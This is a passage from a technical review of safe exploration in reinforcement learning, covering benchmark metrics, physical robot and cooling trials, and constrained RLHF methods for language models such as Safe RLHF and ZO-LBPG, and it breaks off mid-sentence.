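A further theorem links this to the learned model, assuming smooth dynamics, reliable confidence intervals, and predictions that stay close to a normal distribution over all $N$ steps. The method sets the radius of the ellipsoids from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives 4.26 standard deviations for a tolerance of 0.00001. With four variables, however, a normally distributed state lies outside such an ellipsoid about 0.1% of the time, roughly 100 times the tolerance. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be in the safe area,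 but this calculation does not establish the stated tolerance.

The guarantee also holds only once the model is reliable. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early in training, before the model had enough data, and none at the end of training on any of the ten simulated tasks. On the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the backup controller intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned all the points for doing so, but the learning policy never acted. They attribute this to the backup controller and its small invariant set, and consider finding larger sets for such machines an open problem.

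### When there is no way back

Every method so far depends on some kind of recovery being possible. Wendl and colleagues criticise MASE, a 2023 method, for assuming an emergency stop that works in any state. A car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight has no such stop, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each step, an action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period.

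An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has an excellent average, but the product of those probabilities over 1,000 steps, which is its chance of surviving all of them, is only 37%. Most theory of online learning aims to make the average loss shrink to zero, but here the total extra risk has to shrink to zero even as the number of steps grows.

The agent never observes the payoffs. In real life, we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so a lucky escape looks the same as a safe choice. The agent learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does while asking for help less and less often. If the agent asked 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million, its rate of asking would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

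*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which situations come next. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in other states. The same objective can measure total irreversible damage instead of the chance of one catastrophe.

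The mentor takes the place of the safe baseline and has similar limits. The agent aims only to match the mentor, so it may inherit the mentor's mistakes. The agent also relies on similar states needing similar actions. If two states look alike but need opposite actions, applying the mentor's answer for one to the other is dangerous. And if every state is unfamiliar, the agent either keeps asking the mentor forever or takes the kind of risk that Liaw and Plaut proved no algorithm can avoid.

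Asking for help also takes time, and the agent needs somewhere safe to wait for the answer. The SafeMDP simulation is based on a Mars rover that can travel 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth. The rover can stop at the edge of a crater and wait for a reply, but the reply will come too late if it asks while sliding down the slope.

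## Simulation experiments: costs measured during training

The safety proofs assume exact cost estimates, reliable uncertainty intervals or a recovery policy that always works, and agents built from neural networks may have none of these. Researchers can measure how much harm such agents do in simulation, where no one gets hurt. In the tests closest to safe exploration, where every agent began with the same safe policy, SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout training. Most other experiments begin with a randomly initialized network, and their agents often exceed the budget for long periods. In these experiments, some methods without a safety guarantee cause less harm than methods with one.

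### Four ways to score a training run

Suppose the warehouse robot trains for 500 shifts and changes its policy after every 100. Its limit is again 0.1 collisions per shift.

| Shifts | Share of shifts in the yard | Expected collisions per shift | Parcels per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (baseline) | 0% | 0.02 | 6 |
| 101–200 | 50% | 0.22 | 8.5 |
| 201–300 | 70% | 0.30 | 9.5 |
| 301–400 | 40% | 0.18 | 8 |
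| 401–500 | 10% | 0.06 | 6.5 |

The highest cost during training was 0.30 collisions per shift, three times the limit. The total violation, which adds up the excess over the limit, was 40 collisions. The final policy causes 0.06 collisions per shift, so a researcher who tested only that policy might call the method safe. It delivers only half a parcel more per shift than the baseline.

A terrible policy that runs for a single shift raises the highest cost but adds little to the total violation, while a policy slightly over the limit for a whole year adds a lot to the total but barely raises the highest cost. The gain in reward matters too, because a robot that never left the corridor would have no violations but would learn nothing.

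Some researchers report the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Safe periods offset harmful ones in this measure. The robot above averaged 0.156 collisions per shift, about one and a half times the limit, although it ran at roughly two to three times the limit for 300 of its 500 shifts.

### Safety Gym and its successor

Most of these experiments use Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 extension with more robots, tasks and ready-made algorithms. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot called Point or Car has to reach goals, press buttons or push an object, and it incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. Higher levels of each task have more hazards. In the velocity tasks, walking, hopping and swimming robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

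The usual budget is an average total cost of 25 per episode. Kanwar and colleagues object that even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable, so they set the budget to zero in their tests. Their tests of older algorithms show that the choice of budget greatly affects the results.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that the usual measures don't distinguish one long violation from several short ones. They propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode, then take the highest value in each batch of episodes. If a batch had two 50-step episodes whose longest unsafe runs were 3 and 8 steps, it would score 8/50, or 0.16. To compare periods of training, they divide the training into thirds and average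 the worst tenth of the batch scores in each third.

EMCC can distinguish agents that have the same cost rate. Eckel and colleagues built a small test called Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest level, CPO and a method that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and the other method had 0.50, so the other method's worst episodes contained much longer violations.

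Dividing by episode length also corrects for episodes that end early. A hopping robot that soon falls over has little time to break the speed limit, so its total cost looks low. In the first third of training on this task, one method had a lower average cost than another but a higher EMCC (0.85 versus 0.76) because its episodes were much shorter.

But an agent can get a good (low) EMCC score by breaking the rules often and briefly. On a task in which the Point robot circles inside a safe area, the SAC-Lagrangian method ended with an average cost of 182 against a budget of 25, while CPO ended at 13. SAC-Lagrangian's cost rate over training was also more than six times CPO's, yet its EMCC in the last third of training was lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.29. On three levels of Circle2D, the method with the lowest EMCC later in training was one that took the shortest route straight through the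 forbidden circle. Eckel and colleagues recommend checking EMCC against the cost curve to catch such cases.

### SOOPER and its rivals with the same safe start

Wendl and colleagues tested moving an agent from an imperfect simulator to its intended environment. They trained a cautious policy under altered dynamics, then let several methods continue learning under the true dynamics, which they also simulated. They used five tasks from Safety Gym, another benchmark and a race-car simulator, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so comparing seeds shows how much the results depend on chance.

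Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods. SAILR, like SOOPER, hands control to a backup policy. CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost, depending on whether the current policy is over the limit. The third was a standard primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty for cost as it learns. CRPO and the primal-dual method have no safety guarantee during training, but the researchers say practitioners would typically use them to fine-tune a policy from a simulator. All the methods started each task with the same policy.

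For each method, Wendl and colleagues recorded the highest average cost during training and the final gain in reward over the starting policy. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. On tasks where other methods also stayed within the limit, SOOPER's gain was similar to theirs or larger.

Each average came from 128 episodes, which is enough to detect large violations but not small ones. With 128 warehouse shifts, for example, a researcher could estimate a rate of 0.1 collisions per shift only to within about 0.05. But taking the highest of many such averages tends to overstate the peak, so the scoring was not biased in SOOPER's favour.

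In another test, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy entirely on recorded data, using 2 million steps from a task in which the Point robot drives to goals. The training penalized behaviour the data did not cover. All the methods started from this policy, and SOOPER earned more reward than the other methods while staying within the cost limit. The comparison leaves out any harm done while collecting the data.

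SOOPER also learned from camera images in a task that required swinging up a pole on a moving cart without entering a forbidden range of positions. The agent saw only three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Wendl and colleagues first trained a vision network under altered dynamics, and SOOPER then learned a model of how that network's summaries of the images change over time. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and reached nearly the best possible reward, although the theory does not establish whether such summaries contain everything relevant to safety.

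#### What the starting policy contributes

A safe starting policy also helped the agent learn. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find, and started SOOPER from a policy trained on the larger goal. They also tested SAILR with the same starting policy but a hand-written backup that only braked. This version was safe but learned more slowly. Two other versions learned from scratch, one with the trained policy as its backup and the other with the brake. Neither had converged after 200 episodes.

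SOOPER did not need an especially good starting policy. Wendl and colleagues prepared three policies for a harder navigation task, which differed in caution and initial reward. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit with each of them and ended with about the same high reward.

They also tested the rule that ends a practice run when the agent proposes an action that would trigger the baseline. Without this rule, the agent kept incurring high costs on the pole and race-car tasks, because nothing in its practice runs discouraged it from triggering the baseline. With the rule, it needed the baseline less often as training went on. This fits the regret proof, in which interruptions become rarer as the model improves.

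#### A test with random disturbances

SOOPER's safety proof assumes Gaussian noise and has a gap when a single unlucky step can greatly raise the expected cost. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. They reused the main experiment's starting policies, which had been trained without these disturbances. SOOPER still stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and lost little reward.

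This suggests the method does not depend heavily on Gaussian noise. It is weaker evidence about the gap, because many small disturbances to a motor command tend to average out over an episode. A more direct test would use rare events with large consequences.

### Training from random weights

A guarantee that assumes a safe initial policy does not apply to an agent that starts with random weights and exceeds the cost limit. A randomly initialized agent may still happen to be safe at first, because a robot that has not learned to walk is unlikely to reach a forbidden area.

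This happened in the first tests of CPO. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but gave them a cost for leaving a narrower safe strip. In another task, robots collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a simple point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, which only did the circle task. The cost limits were 5 or 10 for the circle tasks and 0.1 or 0.2 for the apple tasks. They ran five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others.

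The experiments compared constrained policy optimization (CPO) with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region. On the ant's circle task, the primal-dual agent stayed roughly within the cost limit for about 350 updates, or 35 million steps, until it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply before the penalty had increased enough to restrain it. CPO recalculates the penalty at each update, and its cost rose almost directly to the limit and stayed near it. With the point robot, CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly.

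When Achiam and colleagues started the primal-dual method with a cautious penalty weight of 1,000 for the point robot, the agent met the cost limit but could lose much of its reward. Fixed penalty weights were even harder to choose. On the ant's circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced an agent that avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

These results support CPO's method of setting the penalty more than they support its worst-case bound, which is too loose to explain them. Most of the published curves include CPO's safety factor in the cost. In a separate comparison, CPO nearly met the true limit even without that factor.

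#### C-TRPO and a penalty method without a guarantee

The original C-TRPO experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the usual cost budget of 25, five seeds and 10 million training steps. They measured total violation as well as final cost, and compared C-TRPO with nine other methods, including P3O. P3O subtracts a penalty when the predicted cost exceeds the budget, but does not guarantee that every policy during training is safe.

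| Task | Measure | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | Total violation | 244 | 1,324 | 11 |
| | Final cost | 18.8 | 25.1 | 21.2 |
| | Final reward | 3,099 | 3,107 | 3,123 |
| Point robot driving to goals | Total violation | 2,460 | 2,532 | 1,215 |
| | Final cost | 29.6 | 28.2 | 17.1 |
| | Final reward | 20.9 | 20.4 | 5.7 |
| Car robot pressing buttons | Total violation | 6,300 | 6,067 | 12,134 |
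| | Final cost | 36.8 | 33.5 | 40.9 |
| | Final reward | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

On the ant task, CPO's total violation was more than five times C-TRPO's, although their final costs differed by only about 6. The theory behind C-TRPO suggests such an improvement, because C-TRPO's trust region shrinks in directions that lead towards the limit. Part of the improvement came from requiring agents over the limit to bring their cost down to 80% of the budget. But averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO without this rule still had less total violation than CPO with it.

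The advantage was much smaller on the navigation tasks. C-TRPO and CPO were about equally unsafe with the Point and Car robots, and both ended over the budget. P3O did better than either on the ant task, with almost no violation and slightly more reward. With the Point robot, P3O roughly halved the total violation but earned almost three quarters less reward. A guarantee for an idealised algorithm is therefore a poor guide to which practical version will do the least harm.

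#### Faster recovery with CSPO

In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues presented CSPO, a primal-dual method that strengthens the penalty as soon as a policy exceeds the cost budget and adjusts it to how sharply cost responds to changes in the policy. They tested it against 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. They recorded how often each method exceeded the budget and how long it took to recover. The table shows the results for the Point robot driving to goals, where an epoch is 20,000 steps.

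| Method | Epochs over the budget | Average epochs to recover | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 66 | 3.1 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 112 | 7.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| APPO | 116 | 4.1 | 24.3 | 23.1 |
| CPPO-PID | 144 | 6.5 | 25.1 | 6.4 |
| FOCOPS | 215 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 15.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with an adjustable penalty, resembles the invented warehouse run. Its final cost was the lowest in the table, but it exceeded the budget for 112 epochs. CSPO also finished within the budget but exceeded it for 66 epochs, which is better but still far from safe exploration. The measure of how often a method exceeds the budget leaves out the first 30% of training, when an agent with random weights may do some of its worst damage.

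Other methods did better than CSPO on some tasks. With a running "half-cheetah" robot, C-TRPO earned 2,749 points to CSPO's 2,008 at almost the same final cost. With a humanoid robot, a projection method called CUP was over the budget for 36 epochs, compared with 101 for CSPO. CSPO's proofs cover convergence and local reductions in cost, but they do not guarantee that every policy will be safe. Its results show that an agent can recover quickly without such a guarantee, but that even a quick recovery involves many violations.

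#### A budget of zero

Kanwar and colleagues tested SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest available cost reduction. They compared it with 11 other methods on eight of the hardest Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million steps. Besides average cost, they reported the share of episodes with no violation and a "safe reward", which counts the reward from any unsafe episode as zero.

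On a task in which the Car robot circles inside a safe area, SB-TRPO completed 99% of its final episodes without a violation and had a safe reward of 7.5. CPO was equally safe but had a safe reward of only about 1. On harder tasks, SB-TRPO was far from zero cost. When the Point robot drove to goals, 68% of episodes had no violations and the average cost was 18, which means the unsafe episodes averaged about 56. On the button task, fewer than half of the episodes were safe.

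CPO and C-TRPO were safer on many of the hard tasks but often achieved nothing useful. On the Point robot's goal task, 86% of CPO's episodes and 88% of C-TRPO's were safe, but both methods had negative rewards because their robots tended to move away from the goals. The safe-reward score slightly overstates how well such robots did, since replacing a negative reward with zero raises the average.

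Kanwar and colleagues explain this by comparing the direction of each update with the direction that raises reward fastest. Updates by CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at right angles to the reward direction or pointed away from it, which suggests that the agents spent much of their time reducing cost. On the Car robot's circle task, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to the reward direction, so they also helped with the task. This agrees with the theorem that a small enough step can lower cost without giving up progress on reward when the directions for lowering cost and raising reward do not conflict.

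The budget can change how well a method appears to work. On the hopping task, C-TRPO earned about 1,600 points in Belouadah and colleagues' tests with a budget of 25, but only about 7 in Kanwar and colleagues' tests with a budget of zero. A zero budget leaves no margin for C-TRPO's trust region to protect. CPO did better on the same task, earning 880 points, about as many as SB-TRPO, with no violations.

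### What simulation cannot show

Researchers usually train each method with three to ten seeds, which is too few to test a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. Even if all five runs of a method stay within the cost limit, the chance that a run exceeds it could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A researcher would need 59 runs with no failures to show that the chance is at most 5%.

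Average costs also don't show how the harm is distributed. In Eckel and colleagues' tests of CPO on the Point robot's goal task, the final policies had an average cost of 42.6. The better half of the test episodes had zero cost, so the other half averaged 85, more than three times the budget. They tested each final policy for only ten episodes, so a few more or fewer high-cost episodes could have changed the average considerably.

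Wendl and colleagues chose how much to alter the dynamics of their simulators, so they could train a starting policy cautious enough to allow for the change. An engineer who moves a policy to a real machine has to estimate how much the machine differs from the simulator, and may overlook something the simulator does not model, such as a worn tyre or a delayed sensor reading.

Published training curves also leave out the runs that researchers used to choose an algorithm's settings. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, set the strength of CSPO's correction to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the velocity tasks. Achiam and colleagues tried different values of a setting that controls how CPO estimates cost advantages. With one value, the agent greatly overestimated how quickly cost would change on the more complex robots, and it took unsafe steps. In a simulator they could discard that value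 and start again, but on a physical robot the search would have broken the safety limit.

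## Experiments and operation on physical machines

Researchers have let agents learn on a few real machines, including small drones, a model race car, a surgical robot and the cooling systems of large buildings. In most of these trials, the agent improved on its starting controller and rarely or never broke its limits. But the trials were small, and failed attempts on the robots usually had minor consequences. Much of the safety came from limits that engineers set by hand rather than from a theorem about learning.

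### Tuning a drone in flight

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. The robot, a drone with four rotors, had to move one metre to the side and settle there within five seconds. SafeOpt adjusted two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacts to its position and speed. It could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash.

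The starting gains kept the drone stable but made it fly badly. A new setting counted as safe if its performance was at least 95% of the starting controller's. The 5% margin was necessary because, with a threshold of 100%, SafeOpt could not have certified any setting besides the starting one.

In 30 flights, totalling two and a half minutes of measured flying, SafeOpt found gains that gave the drone a fast and smooth response. It never tried a setting that performed below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser that begins with the most uncertain setting would have started with gains that make the drone unstable.

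SafeOpt's original theorem does not cover these flights, because Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant and used intervals of two standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 2.3% of the time. If all 30 flights had been at the edge of the certified set, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would have been about 50%. The actual risk was lower, because many flights used settings near the best one, where performance was far above the threshold.

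*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes a serious crash in a later experiment by the same researchers. They gave the drone a different controller and measured performance only by how closely it followed its target position. A setting again counted as safe if it performed well enough, so a dangerous setting could pass the test. SafeOpt therefore moved towards more and more aggressive settings, which amplified the noise in the drone's measurements until it crashed.

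They then added a separate limit of about 29 degrees per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With this limit, SafeOpt stopped expanding its search before it reached the dangerous settings. It also tuned the drone to fly in a circle at 1 metre per second, with another limit of 0.2 metres on the typical tracking error. Data from slower flights helped it certify settings for faster ones, and it raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second before the tracking limit prevented further increases.

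Real hardware also restricts how much data an agent can collect. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023), battery life limited each hardware experiment to 16 or 20 rounds, compared with 60 in simulation. In some experiments, the researchers changed another part of the drone's control system partway through, which could make a previously safe setting unsafe.

### A race car that learns at 60 decisions per second

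SafeOpt chose two numbers before each flight, whereas SOOPER had to send commands to a remote-controlled race car 60 times per second. Wendl and colleagues placed three tyres between the car and its goal. The car could hit a tyre or leave its rectangular arena, and delays in the motors and the motion-tracking system made its movements harder to predict.

The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so hitting one at twice the speed added four times the cost. Each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. The baseline policy came from a simulator and took a cautious route. SOOPER then learned from runs on the real car, with the baseline as its fallback. Over five seeds, it roughly doubled the baseline's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

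Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a baseline trained on recorded data. They collected 25,000 steps by driving the real car with the simulator-trained policy for about ten minutes, then trained a new cautious policy on the recordings. SOOPER again improved on its baseline while staying within the cost limit. This version still depended on the simulator, which had produced the policy that collected the data safely.

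The car also began each attempt from a fresh starting position. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem. A delivery robot in a working warehouse would face this problem because nobody would return it to the start after each attempt.

### Keeping a known way to finish the task

A surgical robot can damage its own delicate arms, and it may have no separate baseline that can take over halfway through a knot. Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, presents a method called SAVED that instead keeps the robot close to states from which it has already completed the task. The method works as follows:

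1. The robot records the states in successful demonstrations.
2. Before each move, it uses a learned model to simulate many possible sequences of moves, each of them several times.
3. It rejects a sequence if any of the simulated runs ends far from the recorded states, or if too many of them break a limit.
4. It makes the first move of the best remaining sequence, then plans again.
5. After a successful attempt, it adds the new states to its records.

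The robot can therefore leave the recorded region as long as it has a plan to return. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition, but the robot returns to a place from which it can finish the task rather than to a home state.

Thananjeyan tested SAVED on a knot-tying task in which one arm learned to wrap a thread around a second arm that followed a fixed script. The robot started with 100 slow demonstrations, had to stay within 1 centimetre of the demonstrated paths, and could move at most 1 centimetre at a time. In 50 attempts, which took about an hour, it tied the knot more than 75% of the time and occasionally strayed outside the path limit. The planner accepted sequences with up to a 20% predicted chance of a violation, so some violations were likely even with an accurate model.

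After training, the robot tied the knot in 20 out of 20 trials. It took 21.9 steps on average, compared with about 34 in the demonstrations. With 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

A similar planner that did not use the recorded states and allowed no predicted violations rarely broke the path limit, but it almost never tied the knot. In this test, the recorded states seem to have helped the robot finish the task more than they helped it stay within the limit.

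A second method, LS3, extends the idea to camera images. A neural network learns to recognise images of states from which the robot is likely to succeed. On the same type of robot, LS3 learned to guide a cable around an obstacle and became faster than its demonstrations. Over three seeds, it still broke the limits, but less often than two other learning methods. Its training data also included earlier violations, as in Recovery RL.

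Thananjeyan leaves safety guarantees for SAVED to future work. The proofs for this family of methods assume that the robot knows how its actions affect its surroundings, apart from random noise, but SAVED and LS3 have to learn this.

### Cooling a data centre

Cooling is a suitable industrial use because temperatures change slowly and engineers can use the existing controller as a safe starting point. The agent tries to use less energy without letting equipment or rooms get too hot.

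Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let an agent control fans and water valves on the server floor of a large Google data centre. It began with a model that predicted no change whatever it did. To learn how the floor responded, it changed each fan and valve at random every 30 seconds:

$$u_{t+1}=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t)\big).$$

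Here $u_t$ is the current setting and $v_t$ is a random change no larger than a fixed cap. The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ came from past operation. If a fan normally ran at 40% to 80% of full speed and the cap was 5 points, a fan at 78% could next run anywhere from 73% to 80%.

This rule kept every setting within its usual range, but it allowed combinations that the old controllers had never used. It also put no direct limit on temperature during exploration. The agent explored for three hours, then used its model to choose settings that kept temperature and air pressure near their targets at low cost.

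Lazic and colleagues trained one model on three hours of exploration and another on a week of records from the old controllers, which was 56 times as much data. Under comparable conditions, the controller based on exploration had about 7% lower running costs. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other settings.

The agent cut the cost of cooling the server floor by 6% compared with the old controllers when it regulated the same temperature as they did, and by about 9% when it directly regulated the temperature of the air reaching the servers. The old controllers were cheaper when the cooling water was cold and the servers were less busy. Each of the agent's tests lasted only about a day, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate of the savings would require longer tests. They describe no rule for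 returning control to the old system.

### Cooling two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran longer tests and described more safeguards. Their agent controlled two cooling plants, one for a university campus and one for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The starting policy was a set of rules from Trane, which makes building control systems.

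Every five minutes, the agent generated up to 100,000 possible actions that met 59 fixed rules, most of them small changes from the previous settings. A group of neural networks then predicted each action's effect on energy use and on the quantities, such as temperature, covered by 24 further limits. The agent rejected an action if any of these quantities could exceed its limit after adding an allowance for uncertainty to the prediction. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use, but it sometimes explored using an optimistic estimate. It retrained the networks every day.

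The building's own control system checked each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment, or switch back to Trane's rules. Engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that decision to the networks, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a mistake would last a long time.

In each three-month test, the agent and the old controller ran the equipment on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent saved 9% of the energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. The savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment was already running near full capacity.

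The agent broke some of the 24 limits about as often as the old controller did, partly because some limits were too strict for either controller to meet. The rules also sometimes conflicted, which left the agent with no permitted action. The building managers had never had to specify their needs so precisely, and Luo and colleagues worked with them and Trane to correct the list of requirements. They also fixed software and faulty sensor data during the tests. Because the agent had regular help from engineers, its savings don't measure what it would achieve alone.

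*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) reported that Google had handed over its data centre cooling controls to an AI system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes. The survey does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system might only have used predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who include Google and DeepMind staff, say their reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in those data centres.

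### Engineered limits and learned limits

These trials are better evidence for a learning method when the agent had to rely on its own estimates to avoid harm. The table lists those harms separately from the limits that held regardless of what the agent had learned.

| Machine | Limits that did not depend on learning | Harm that the agent's estimates had to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Only two gains could change | A crash caused by unstable gains |
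| Race car | The normal range of steering and throttle | Hitting a tyre or leaving the arena |
| Surgical robot | Moves of at most 1 centimetre | Straying too far from the demonstrated path |
| Server floor | A range and a cap on changes for each fan and valve | Overheating within those ranges |
| Commercial buildings | 59 rules on actions, plus checks by the building's control system | Breaking the 24 limits on later conditions |

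The drone and the race car are the clearest tests of safe exploration, because both could easily have crashed if the agent's estimates had been wrong. But they were small machines operating in rooms with motion-tracking cameras, and each attempt was separate. In the data centre and the commercial buildings, where a failure could affect many people, engineers gave the agents less freedom. A cooling agent with a poor model would probably have wasted energy before it caused serious damage, and in the commercial buildings the old controller could take over.

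## Fine-tuning language models from a safe starting model

Chatbot developers also start from a model they know and limit how far training can move it. But the usual methods control harm only in the finished model, and staying close to the starting model does not by itself prevent harm. One recent method, ZO-LBPG, aims to keep every model that produces replies during training within the harm limit. It appeared to do so in a small language-model experiment, but with some loss of helpfulness, and each run needed about 157 million simulated human judgements.

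### The same terms for text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually been trained to imitate good replies. A cost model can score harmfulness just as the reward model scores helpfulness.

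To keep the language model near the reference, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a whole reply and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. CPO's trust region moves with the current policy, but this penalty always refers to the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective:

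$$\pi^*(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies to a prompt are harmful and the reward model scores them 2 points higher than the rest. Their share rises to 7% with $\beta=1$ and to 36% with $\beta=0.5$. The penalty limits overall change from the reference model but sets no specific limit on harm.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added such a budget. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model's score is positive for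 harmful replies and negative for harmless ones.

Ideally, no reply would have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee for every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, very harmless replies can offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 have an average cost of −0.8.

In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training maximises

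$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big],$$

where $d$ is the budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the budget and falls when it is under.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, collecting new replies and labels each time. From the second round, they also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. The final model was also more helpful, scoring 364 points above Alpaca-7B on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. They also tried seven fixed weights for the cost. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

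More than half of the starting model's replies were harmful, so this was not safe exploration. Even a safe starting model would not have been enough, because $\lambda$ starts to rise only after the cost has passed the budget, as in the primal-dual tests on the simulated ant. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also read images, adds to this delay by estimating the current cost from a moving average of the cost model's scores, so the multiplier responds partly to earlier versions of the model.

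Later methods change either the cost limit or the stage at which it applies. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2025 method called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

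### How ZO-LBPG keeps every sampled model safe

Chen and colleagues are stricter, requiring every policy that produces replies for evaluators to be within the limit. Their algorithm, zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG), is called "zeroth-order" because it finds out how to improve by trying small changes to the model instead of calculating derivatives. The changed copies also write replies, so they must be safe too.

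The algorithm trains no reward or cost model and learns directly from human judgements. It needs a starting model that meets every limit with some margin, such as a reference model trained on demonstrations. Chen and colleagues score harmlessness instead of harm, so the margin is the average harmlessness minus a required minimum. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The current model answers a set of prompts, and several evaluators state whether each reply meets the limit, yes or no. The algorithm estimates the margin from the answers and subtracts an allowance for error.
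2. Copies of the model, each with a small random change to its parameters, answer some of the same prompts. Evaluators compare each copy's reply with the original's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The algorithm combines these comparisons into an update that improves helpfulness, with a log barrier that pushes the model away from the limit.

Yes-or-no answers can be used to estimate how far a reply's harmlessness is above the minimum if evaluators are less consistent about borderline replies. In the experiments, the chance of a "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is this margin. If 50% of evaluators approve a reply, the algorithm estimates that $z$ is 0. If 60% approve, the estimate is 0.41, and if 90% approve, it is 2.2.

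The comparisons give the direction of improvement. If $v_n$ is the direction in which copy $n$ differs from the current model, $\mu$ is the length of the change and $z_n$ is the difference in quality inferred from the evaluators' votes, the estimated gradient is

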